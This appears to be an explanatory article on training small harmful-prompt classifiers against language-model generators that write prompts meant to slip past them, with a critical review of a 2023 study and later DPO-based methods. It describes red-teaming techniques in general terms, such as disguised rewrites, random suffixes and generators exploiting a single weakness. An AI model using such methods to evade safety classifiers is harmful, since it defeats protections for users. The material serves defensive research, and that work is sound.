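# Training a harmful-prompt detector against a prompt generator

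## Harmful-prompt detection and the idea of training against an attacker

A harmful prompt is a request that a language model should not fulfil, such as one for help with a violent crime. Harmful-prompt detection means recognising such requests from their text before the language model answers. Developers usually use a second, much smaller model, the judge, to label each prompt harmful or harmless. Many papers call the judge a guard model when it screens the inputs of a deployed system.

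A judge learns from labelled examples and tends to fail on prompts unlike them. Attackers will look for those prompts, so researchers have tried to find them first. In each round of training, another language model, the generator, writes prompts meant to get past the judge, a person or a further model labels them correctly, and the judge trains on the ones it got wrong.

### Where the judge sits and what it looks for

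*Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a classifier receives each prompt first and either blocks it or forwards it to the language model. The paper's classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, has 66 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. Much of the appeal of such a small classifier is that developers can update it when a new type of attack appears, without changing the large model.

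In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one guard model to label whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant's reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. When the assistant refuses a harmful request, for example, the prompt is harmful but the reply is not. A prompt detector needs only the first label, and *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) describes running WildGuard this way, with the reply field left empty.

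Toxic-comment detection is an older task that differs from harmful-prompt detection. Its standard data come from Wikipedia discussion pages, with labels such as obscene, threat and insult. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, told their annotators to count a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger they had just met online. This tests how a message affects its reader, whereas a harmful prompt does its damage through the answer and can be polite. A request to fix some code can also be toxic, if it is full of insults, without being a harmful prompt.

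*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared how often prompts were offensive with how often they drew offensive replies. A language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions, though only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves. An offensive reply also doesn't prove that the prompt was harmful. The generator that drew offensive replies most often, over 40% of the time, had converged on variants of one innocuous hypothetical question. A judge shouldn't block that question, because the fault lay in the chatbot.

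### Why the line is hard to draw

Harmful-prompt detectors have the most trouble with contentious questions that are legitimate topics of discussion and innocent-looking ones that have a harmful aim. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023) give their judge the task of telling the two apart.

A prompt's wording or form can make a harmless request look harmful or a harmful one look harmless. "How to kill a Python process?" contains an alarming verb but is about a stuck computer program. Rao and colleagues included harmless prompts of this sort in their training data, covering homonyms, figurative language, historical events and other categories, along with harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Their set also includes 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless prompts that a model rewrote to disguise them, using tactics from real jailbreaks, which are prompts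 built to get around a model's safety training. Because the two counts are so close, a judge gains little from treating the disguise itself as a sign of harm. A judge that learns such shortcuts will over-flag, meaning that it calls harmless prompts harmful because they share words or form with harmful ones.

People disagree about which prompts are harmful, too. Three annotators labelled each item in the WildGuard test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for whether a reply was a refusal but only 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful. The final labels are majority votes, so when a judge scores a few points below 100% on such a test, some of the missing points may be due to debatable labels.

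### Teaching a model by example

Fine-tuning is one of two common ways to make a model learn from examples. It continues the training of an existing model on new labelled examples and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These changes last until someone trains the model again. Dinan and colleagues, for instance, took the general-purpose language model BERT, added one layer that classifies text as offensive or safe, and trained the whole network on labelled comments.

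In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts examples into the prompt, and the model produces similar text for as long as they stay there. One generator in the study by Perez and colleagues used prompts that each contained five earlier questions, drawn at random with a heavy preference for those that had provoked offensive replies. In-context learning takes little compute and works on models whose weights the user can't change, but the examples must fit in the prompt.

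### Reading the scores

Suppose a judge labels 100 prompts, of which 20 are truly harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the judge labels correctly, here (16 + 72) / 100, or 88%. That is only eight percentage points better than a judge that never flags anything, which would get 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 16 / 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the judge flags, here 16 / 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 73% here, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

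F1 depends on the class being scored. In the table, F1 is 92% for the harmless class and 88% as an average weighted by class size. Choosing the weighted average can hide a large difference between judges. On the Wikipedia comments, where roughly one in ten is offensive, Dinan and colleagues' BERT classifier beat a simple word-vector classifier by 12 points on F1 for the offensive class (83.4% against 71.4%), but by under 2 points on weighted F1 (96.7% against 94.8%), so they preferred the offensive-class figure.

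Most judges produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Lowering the threshold in the example might catch 19 of the 20 harmful prompts while flagging 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Recall would rise to 95%, precision would drop to 44%, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, would rise from 10% to 30%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPR is the area under a plot of precision against recall. Random scores give an AUPR near the share of harmful prompts in the test, which is 0.2 here, so AUPR values from tests with different shares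 can't be compared directly.

Precision also depends on what share of the prompts are harmful. The judge in the table has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, then out of 10,000 prompts it would flag 80 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7%. A judge can therefore score well on a test set that is half harmful and still raise too many false alarms for daily use.

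The training loop adds another measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of generated prompts that are harmful but that the judge calls harmless. If a generator had written the 100 prompts above, its fooling rate would be 4%, even though the judge missed 20% of the harmful ones. The fooling rate can therefore fall either because the judge improves or because the generator writes fewer harmful prompts.

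### Where the idea comes from

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. Their generator G turns random noise z into samples such as images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x came from the real data. Both networks train on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

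The first average is over real samples and the second is over generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. The best possible discriminator for a fixed generator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. Once the generator matches the data, D(x) is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real.

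Prompt detection borrows the opposed training of generative adversarial networks (GANs) but little else. When a GAN is used to make realistic images, training has succeeded if the discriminator can only guess which images are real. Here the goal is a working detector, so the same result would be a failure. Labeling also takes more work, because a GAN's samples can be labeled automatically as real or generated, while someone has to check whether a generated prompt is harmful.

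The practice of working in rounds comes from experiments with human attackers. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, then retrained the classifier on those messages. They did this for three rounds, collecting 1,000 messages in each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the messages that workers wrote with no classifier to fool, but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the messages from the three adversarial rounds. The word "not" became more common.

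Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran the same kind of cycle on a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model became harder to fool between the first and second rounds. Confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of the examples to 8.1%, and the mean number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The main drawback is that other people had to check the errors. Before that check, the second-round figure was 16.6%, so about half of the apparent errors didn't hold up. Without the check, the loop would have trained the model on many wrong labels.

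Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a general platform. Its hate-speech task ran for four rounds, with retraining after each. For about half the entries in the later rounds, annotators also made a minimal edit that flipped the correct label, which shows the model where the boundary between labels lies. Error rates fell over the rounds. Kiela and colleagues also warn that progress can be circular, because attackers concentrate on the latest weakness and the retrained model loses what it had learned earlier. They recommend testing each new model on the data from every round as well as on a good fixed test set.

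*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the threshold problem. It describes a classifier trained to reject story continuations, which are a model's outputs, if a character came to harm in them. After three rounds of attack and retraining, contractors with a rewriting tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. Ordinary test data showed no improvement, as the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after the attacks. It reached that low miss rate by also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless continuations. A story generator can replace a rejected continuation by drawing another, but a person whose legitimate question is blocked doesn't get an answer, so a prompt classifier can't reject that many harmless prompts to catch more harmful ones.

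A language model can write many attempted attacks, but many of them turn out to be harmless. In one round of that experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase the human attacks. They kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through and sent them to human labellers, who found only 21% of those in the training set injurious.

Perez and colleagues removed the human writers. Besides giving the generator in-context examples, they tried fine-tuning it on questions that had worked, and reinforcement learning that rewarded it more for questions that drew more offensive replies. The strongest version of reinforcement learning produced the innocuous hypothetical mentioned above, and 78% of its questions contained the same word, so the generator was mostly exploiting a single weakness instead of finding others. The classifier and the chatbot stayed fixed throughout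 because the aim was to find failures. O'Neill and colleagues name all these studies as direct predecessors except Dinan's and the 2014 paper on images. They do borrow the min-max framing from the 2014 paper.

### What the loop is not

Many researchers train classifiers on altered prompts without a feedback loop. For Adversarial Prompt Shield, for example, Kim and colleagues took existing labelled conversations and appended strings of random words, or of words and punctuation, to imitate attacks that add a meaningless suffix to a harmful request. They report that the classifier can cut the success rate of such attacks by up to 60%. Random noise doesn't change the meaning of a request, so the original label still applies and no annotator is needed. But the researchers chose in advance which weakness to target, and the noise doesn't adapt to the classifier's mistakes.

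Other systems also run a loop, but they retrain the answering model rather than the detector. In *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a generator attacks an answering model, and after each round both train on pairs of outputs, one to prefer and one to avoid. The generator learns to prefer prompts that drew unsafe replies, and the answering model learns to prefer safe replies. Over three rounds, the attack success rate on the paper's own test prompts fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, labels the 125,000 replies in each round as safe or unsafe, and its weights never change.

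*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to update the attacker and the answering model in turn. The guard model Qwen3Guard supplies the reward, which penalises unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests. Qwen3Guard is also the default safety judge in the evaluation, so a blind spot in it could distort the training and go unnoticed in the results. However, Wen and colleagues compare its verdicts with GPT-4o's.

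Researchers disagree about which model to train. Wen and colleagues argue that external filters often fail against rewritten prompts and that safety has to be built into the answering model itself. Kim and colleagues object that retraining a large model for every new attack is expensive and may make its answers worse. Developers can train both models, but a falling attack success rate in SEAS or MAGIC measures how well the answering model has learned to refuse, not whether adversarial rounds would improve a judge.

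## The 2023 experiment that paired a prompt generator with a judge

In August 2023, O'Neill and colleagues trained a judge against a prompt generator in adversarial rounds and tested it after each one. The judge was ada, the cheapest GPT-3 model that OpenAI then offered, and the generator was gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more capable chat model. After five rounds, ada labelled 98.1% of a held-out test set correctly, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

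The lead over GPT-4 is too large to be luck. It is much less clear that the generator deserves the credit for it.

### How the loop ran

The seed data were 150 prompts, half harmful and half contentious but acceptable. One acceptable prompt was a request to discuss how genetic engineering might help developing countries. One harmful prompt was a request for illegal websites on the pretext of wanting to avoid them. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned ada on the seed data for 10 epochs (passes through the training examples).

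Five rounds followed, and each went like this:

1. The generator writes prompts. Its instructions ask for varied topics and styles, and it sees examples of earlier prompts that fooled the judge.
2. The judge labels each prompt harmful or harmless.
3. A human annotator labels each prompt as well, or discards it.
4. Once there are 50 human-labelled prompts, the researchers fine-tune the judge for 5 epochs and start the next round.

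The annotator's label counts as the truth. Annotators could discard a prompt only if it was gibberish or missed the point of the task, usually because gpt-3.5-turbo had refused to write a harmful prompt. Discards were rare and didn't count towards the 50, so refusals took a little of the annotators' time but never entered the training data.

By the end the researchers had 400 labelled training prompts, 150 from the seed data and 250 from the generator. This is far fewer than Dinan and colleagues had in their experiment with human attackers, where they collected 1,000 messages in every round. Each prompt is also a single message, not part of a conversation, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that their method is weaker when a conversation turns harmful over several messages.

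### What each model is supposed to optimise

Let C(p) be the judge's estimate of the probability that prompt p is harmful, and let y be the annotator's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The generator should write prompts that the annotator calls harmful and the judge calls harmless. As a quantity to maximise, averaged over the prompts it writes, that is

E[y × (1 − C(p))]

A harmful prompt scores close to 1 if the judge is confident that it is harmless, and close to 0 if the judge flags it. When the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, C(p) is 0 or 1 and the average is the fooling rate. Harmless prompts always score 0, even when the judge wrongly flags them, so this objective would not reward a generator for exposing over-flagging.

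The judge's training should minimise binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting things into two classes. Over N labelled prompts it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log C(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − C(p))]

Only one of the two terms applies to any given prompt. For a harmful prompt, the loss is −log C(p), which is 0.11 if the judge estimates the probability of harm at 0.9 and 2.30 if it estimates 0.1. For a harmless prompt, the loss is −log(1 − C(p)), which is 2.30 and 0.11 for the same two estimates.

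O'Neill and colleagues printed log C(p) in both terms of the judge's loss. The labels then cancel out, because y log C(p) + (1 − y) log C(p) equals log C(p), and the judge could minimise its loss by calling every prompt harmful. Ada can't have trained on this formula, since the finished judge did not flag the harmless test prompts. OpenAI's fine-tuning service ran the training and let the researchers control only a few settings, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the paper.

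### Only the judge's weights changed

In their abstract, O'Neill and colleagues describe the generator as fine-tuned to write harmful prompts, but in the paper's limitations they report that they were unable to fine-tune it and used in-context learning instead. The "adversarial fine-tuning" of the title therefore applies only to the judge. The generator's objective describes what the researchers hoped it would do, but no training procedure optimised that objective.

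OpenAI's timetable probably explains this. In a post of 6 July 2023, *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company said it expected to open fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo later that year. It did so on 22 August, with *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. That was the same month as the paper, too late to be of much use. Even then, OpenAI might have rejected a file of harmful prompts, because it used its moderation tools to screen fine-tuning data for unsafe content. O'Neill and colleagues wrote that they were looking at Llama and Falcon, two model families with downloadable weights, as generators they could train.

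From early on, they had wanted to train both models. On 22 May 2023, charlieoneill11 (2023), the GitHub account of the paper's first author, posted a short script for the loop. A person labels each generated prompt 0 or 1, the judge gives its own label, and the script adds a message with both labels to the generator's context. The script also saves harmful prompts that the judge missed to a separate training file for the generator. After a set number of prompts, it submits fine-tuning jobs for both models.

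Nobody outside the team knows whether the experiments used a later version of this script. The posted version could not have run on the services OpenAI offered the public at the time. It uses a fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo three months before OpenAI opened that option to everyone, though some customers had access through a private beta. It also sends its questions to ada through the chat interface, but ada used the older text-completion interface.

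Other mistakes would have spoiled the results without stopping the program:

- The instruction to the judge asks for "1" if the prompt is harmful and also "1" if it is not.
- The code compares the person's typed answer, which is text, with the number 0. The two never match, so the generator always receives the message that the person found its prompt harmful.
- The generator's training file has each successful prompt as the input and "1" as the desired output. Fine-tuning on that file would teach the generator to answer "1", not to write prompts.

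The posted script's data also differs from that of the published procedure. The script has no option to discard a prompt. To balance the judge's training data, it asks gpt-3.5-turbo for an ordinary harmless prompt and stores the reply as harmless without showing it to anyone. Such prompts would probably have been much easier for a judge to classify than the contentious ones in the paper.

These look like first-draft errors, and the team may have fixed all of them before collecting any data. The script is better evidence of the original plan, in which both models would learn from each round. The abstract may describe that plan.

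### The judge's scores after each round

| Round | Human-labelled training prompts so far | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed data only) | 150 | 80.0% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 200 | 94.4% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 250 | 95.2% | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 300 | 95.5% | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 350 | 97.5% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 400 | 98.1% | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

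With only the seed data, ada scored lower than both GPT-3.5 (83.5% on the same test set) and GPT-4. It overtook both in round one.

Precision rose from 0.79 to 1.0 in that round and stayed there. From then on, virtually every prompt that ada flagged was harmful, and nearly all its remaining mistakes were harmful prompts it missed. In round four, ada missed 5% of the harmful prompts, which lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, so about half of the test prompts must have been harmful.

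From round one onwards, each value in the AUROC column equals the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts that ada let through. In round five, for example, the average of 0.96 and 1.0 is 0.98. An AUROC has that value when it is calculated from yes-or-no labels instead of the judge's underlying scores, so the column probably doesn't measure how well ada ranked prompts from most to least harmful, or how it would do at a different threshold.

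O'Neill and colleagues suggest that precision was high because harmful prompts contain distinct patterns that ada could detect. That may be true of their data, but the generator's prompts covered a narrow range, and harmful requests from real users might not share those patterns.

The paper also reports figures for ada before any training, and one of them must be wrong. It gives ada's recall as 0.00, which would mean ada caught no harmful prompts, but the other figures fit a model that flags everything. Such a model has a recall of 1, so 0.00 may be a misprint for 1.00. The error doesn't affect the other results, because the useful starting point is ada after training on the seed data.

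### GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether ada's fine-tuning was necessary. They put labelled prompts into GPT-3.5's context, adding more at each step, and had the model label the same test set. Its AUROC peaked in the low 0.90s and stayed below ada's.

This is decent evidence for fine-tuning, because ada did better than GPT-3.5, a far stronger model. But the amounts of data were only loosely comparable. O'Neill and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 was given a similar number of examples to ada, at least to within an order of magnitude, so ada could have had several times as many. The gap is also only a few prompts. If these AUROC figures come from yes-or-no labels too, an AUROC of 0.92 on a test set that is half harmful means about 8 mistakes per 100 prompts, compared with 2 for ada after round five.

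### Which versions fooled which

O'Neill and colleagues measured the fooling rate for different pairings of generator and judge versions to separate the judge's progress from the generator's. The generator versions differed in how many examples they had in context, and the judge versions differed in how many rounds of training they had received.

Later judges were harder to fool, and most of the improvement came within the first two rounds of fine-tuning. The comparison tests each generator against several judges, so the improvement can be attributed to the judge. This is the paper's best evidence that ada got better at handling the generator's prompts, as distinct from the test prompts.

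The generator, however, seems to have become worse at fooling the judge as it was given more examples. In their caption, O'Neill and colleagues say that fooling rates fall along both the rows and the columns, which they take as progress by both models. But if extra examples had made the generator a better attacker, its fooling rate against any one judge should have risen. A falling rate means that the generator wrote either fewer harmful prompts or ones that were easier to spot. The judge may therefore never have faced an improving generator.

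### Did ada really beat GPT-4?

In the abstract, O'Neill and colleagues put ada's accuracy 13% above GPT-4's. They mean percentage points, from 85.0% to 98.1%.

The test set had about 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93% to 99% for ada and from 77% to 91% for GPT-4. The intervals don't overlap. Both models labelled the same prompts, which allows a stricter comparison. Ada made about 2 mistakes and GPT-4 about 15. The assumption least favourable to ada is that none of these mistakes were on the same prompt. Even then, if the two models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 2 would turn up about once in 400 tests. So ada was better than GPT-4 on prompts like these, as labelled by these annotators.

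The exact percentages are harder to trust. On 100 prompts, every score must be a whole number, but most of the published scores aren't. A slightly larger or smaller test set wouldn't explain them either. Ada scored 95.2% after round two and 95.5% after round three, and one extra correct answer could make a difference that small only if the test set had at least 250 prompts. The scores could also be averages over several runs. This problem makes the numbers impossible to check, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, because a test set larger than 100 would make the confidence intervals narrower and ada's lead more secure.

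More seriously, it is unclear which prompts were in the test. According to the abstract, GPT-4 had failed to detect the harmful ones. It should then have caught almost none of them, yet O'Neill and colleagues report a recall of 0.74, meaning it caught about three quarters. Perhaps GPT-4 had originally answered these prompts like any other request, and recognised most of them as harmful once the researchers asked it for a label. Or its responses may have varied from one attempt to the next. Either way, if the researchers did choose prompts because GPT-4 had trouble with them, that choice lowered its score. GPT-4 would probably have done better on harmful prompts chosen without regard to its mistakes, and ada's lead would have been smaller.

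GPT-4's mistakes were also mostly missed harmful prompts. Half of the 100 prompts were harmful, so a recall of 0.74 means GPT-4 missed 13 of them, which leaves only about 2 mistakes where it flagged a harmless prompt. This pattern could arise if the prompts were chosen because GPT-4 had missed them, or if GPT-4 was more lenient than the annotators about what counts as harmful. Some of the labels are debatable. Two of the paper's examples from round five both ask for technical detail on the pretext of writing fiction, but the annotators labelled one harmful and the other harmless. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples could be labelled either way.

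Ada had hundreds of labelled examples from which to learn what the annotators counted as harmful, while GPT-4 had no training on their labels and had to rely on its own idea of a harmful prompt. The GPT-3.5 results roughly show how much examples matter. Without them, GPT-3.5 was right 83.5% of the time, and with them its AUROC reached the low 0.90s. Accuracy and AUROC are nearly equivalent for yes-or-no answers on a test where half the prompts are harmful, so examples alone closed about half of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the finished judge. GPT-4 would presumably have improved too, so a fair comparison would have given it the same examples, or at least a written description of the annotators' standard.

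The experiment still supports a narrower but useful claim. A developer with a particular policy on harmful prompts can fine-tune a small, cheap model on a few hundred examples, and that model may apply the policy more faithfully than a much larger model that was never given it. This doesn't mean ada understood harm better than GPT-4 did. Ada did poorly outside its own task, classifying only 59% of Wikipedia comments correctly before further training.

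### Did the adversarial rounds help?

Ada's accuracy rose by 18.1 points over the five rounds, and 14.4 of those points came in round one. That round cut ada's mistakes from about 20 to about 6, and chance would produce a difference of that size less than 1% of the time.

The experiment can't show that the loop kept finding new weaknesses after the first round, as it was supposed to. From round one to round five, ada went from about 6 mistakes to about 2. Even if it fixed four prompts and got no new ones wrong, two equally good judges would differ by that much by chance in one test out of eight. The scores rise in every round, which is mildly encouraging, but the increases are so small that a couple of debatable labels could account for the whole trend.

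Round one needs some explaining as well. It combined several changes, any of which could have helped:

- Ada had 50 more labelled prompts, a third as many again as in the seed data.
- It trained for 5 more epochs.
- The new prompts came from a generator that was trying to fool it.

Only the last of these relates to adversarial training. To isolate its effect, O'Neill and colleagues would have needed to train a second copy of ada for the same 5 epochs on 50 ordinary prompts, labelled by the same people but written without reference to the judge's mistakes. They did not run this control. If that copy had also reached 94%, the generator's prompts would have been no more useful for training than ordinary ones, which take less effort to collect.

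The paper's appendix gives a further reason for suspicion. While ada trained on the seed data, its loss fluctuated wildly, and O'Neill and colleagues couldn't smooth it out by trying different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The fluctuations almost disappeared after that initial fine-tuning. Ada may therefore have scored only 80.0% at the start because its training had gone badly, not because it had learned all it could from the seed prompts. In that case, part of the improvement in round one would be a recovery that any further training could have produced.

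The generator may still have helped. Training on a prompt written to exploit a weakness should improve the judge more than training on a random one, and the fooling rates did fall sharply in the early rounds. But these results would also be unsurprising if ordinary prompts were just as useful for training.

### Can anyone repeat the experiment?

The experiment can no longer be repeated with the original models. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for ada. The shutdown included fine-tuned versions, so the trained judge is no longer available either. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gave a later date for ada on Microsoft's cloud, 5 July 2024, but only for customers who had set it up before July 2023.

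OpenAI suggested babbage-002 as a replacement for ada, but stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it on 28 October 2024. *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list on endoflife.date, lists the shutdown date for babbage-002 as 28 September 2026.

The other models are just as hard to get. The versions of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI offered in mid-2023 went offline in September 2024. Two versions of GPT-4 date from before the paper. OpenAI retired the older one, gpt-4-0314, in March 2026, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the other, gpt-4-0613, was retired on 23 October 2026.

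All of these models were long out of date by then. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to endoflife.date. GPT-4's 85.0% does not show how a model several generations newer would label the same prompts.

Fine-tuning a current OpenAI model instead is barely an option, because the company closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Researchers who want to try the loop again will have to use models whose weights they can download. They could then add the missing control group and finally train the generator as well, though this wouldn't settle whether ada's scores were right.

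## How the generator learns to find the judge's mistakes

O'Neill and colleagues couldn't change their generator's weights, so the generator could learn only from the examples in its prompt. Later teams used generators they could download and train. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoGuard, a judge the team first released in February 2025. Its main version has half a billion parameters and screens text in English, French, German and Spanish. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, describes a judge of 300 million parameters. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's loop to Chinese, with judges of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

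All three teams took their generator from Dolphin, a family of open-weight models built to comply with nearly any request. A compliant generator avoids most of the refusals that the 2023 annotators had to discard, though Deng and colleagues still had to filter some out.

| Method | What the generator learns from | What changes | What it writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning (O'Neill and colleagues) | Harmful prompts that the judge missed | The examples in its prompt | Similar prompts on other topics |
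| Preference optimisation (Deng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) | Pairs of rewrites of one seed prompt, usually one that fooled the judge and one that didn't | Its weights | New rewrites of the seed prompts |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Ilin and colleagues) | Existing prompts that the judge finds hard | Its weights | New prompts, safe or unsafe as instructed |
| Reinforcement learning (Ilin and colleagues) | The judge's loss on each prompt it writes | Its weights | New prompts, safe or unsafe as instructed |

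### Learning without new weights

O'Neill and colleagues argue that in-context learning can stand in for training. They cite research in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, seem to do something like gradient descent as they read examples. That research was mostly on simple problems such as linear regression, so it only weakly supports the idea that a generator can learn to attack a judge this way.

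The generator also gets examples only of prompts that fooled the judge. Without failed prompts for comparison, it can't identify which feature made a prompt succeed, so it may copy the wrong one. That could be part of why extra examples seemed to make the 2023 generator worse.

Some newer systems store attack strategies instead of single prompts. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the guard checks whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy. After each round, the system derives candidate strategies from the attack results, tests them in training environments, and adds the ones that pass to an archive. *DARWIN* (2026) updates a similar pool of strategies using feedback from the current guard. The resulting guard resisted unfamiliar types of attack better than one trained against an attacker without that feedback. An archive also keeps old attacks available, which should help with the forgetting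 that Kiela and colleagues warned about.

### Learning from pairs of rewrites

DuoGuard's generator starts from a labelled seed prompt and writes eight rewrites of it in the target language. It has separate instructions for harmful and harmless seeds, so each rewrite is supposed to keep its seed's label. The current judge then labels all eight. Deng and colleagues define the reward for a rewrite x̃ as

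r(x̃) = −log p_θ(y | x̃)

Here y is the seed's label, θ denotes the judge's weights, and p_θ(y | x̃) is the probability the judge gives that label. The reward is low when the judge is confident and correct, and it grows without limit as the judge becomes confident of the wrong label. The generator's reward equals the judge's loss on that rewrite.

The generator never trains on this number directly. Deng and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of texts with one marked as better. They chose it over proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, because it is more stable and takes less computing power. A rewrite that the judge gets wrong is the preferred member of a pair, and a rewrite of the same seed that the judge gets right is the other. The generator minimises

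L = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β log [p_φ(w | x) / p_ref(w | x)] − β log [p_φ(l | x) / p_ref(l | x)] )

- N is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over them.
- x is the seed prompt, w the preferred rewrite and l the other one.
- p_φ(w | x) is the probability that the generator, with its current weights φ, would write w when given x.
- p_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference copy of the generator.
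- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the loss ties the generator to the reference copy.

If the generator starts out identical to the reference, both ratios are initially 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss on each pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio for w rises relative to the ratio for l.

DuoGuard sets β to only 0.01, which lets the generator move far from the reference model. In theory, a fully trained generator would write each rewrite with probability proportional to p_ref(x̃ | x) × e^(r(x̃)/β). If two rewrites are equally likely under the reference model, and the judge gives the correct label a probability of 50% for one and 45% for the other, the generator would be nearly 38,000 times as likely to write the second. Real training stops far short of this because the generator makes a single pass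 over the pairs at a very low learning rate.

Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two rewrites. A generator can reduce the loss while making both rewrites less likely, as long as l's probability drops faster, and the lost probability then goes to text that nobody has checked. Deng and colleagues list an "RPO alpha" setting of 0.4. In widely used DPO software, this setting adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred text, so it probably served as a safeguard.

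Turning rewards into preference pairs also discards information. In the paper's theory, the chance that one rewrite is preferred to another depends on the difference between their rewards, so a confident mistake by the judge counts for more than a narrow one. The working algorithm considers only whether each rewrite fooled the judge. This makes the signal cruder, but it also prevents the generator from gaining anything extra from an extreme reward.

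A seed produces no pair if none of its rewrites fool the judge. If each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of fooling the judge, eight rewrites give at least one success for about a third of the seeds, and four do so for under a fifth. As the judge improves, fewer rewrites fool it, so the generator has fewer pairs to learn from. More rewrites per seed would help, but writing them is already the slowest part of the loop. One iteration takes Deng and colleagues about 48 hours, compared with 16 for training the generator and 10 for training the judge.

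### Four grades of rewrite

CHILLGuard's generator writes four rewrites per seed prompt. The judge labels each one, and the original, untrained generator scores it for quality from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues combine the two results into four levels:

| | Judge wrong | Judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score 3 or more | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Quality score below 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

The first choice for a pair is a level 1 rewrite preferred to a level 4 one, followed by level 1 over level 3, then level 2 over level 4. Level 2 over level 3 is excluded because comparing two poor rewrites would mostly add noise.

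DuoGuard also has four levels, but its score measures how harmful a rewrite is, to check that the seed's label still applies. A rewrite that fools the judge but fails this check can never be the preferred one, and is sometimes used as the one to avoid. Under CHILLGuard's looser rules, a poor rewrite that fooled the judge can be preferred over a good one that didn't. If the poor rewrite had changed from harmful to harmless, the generator learns to prefer it even though the judge was right about it.

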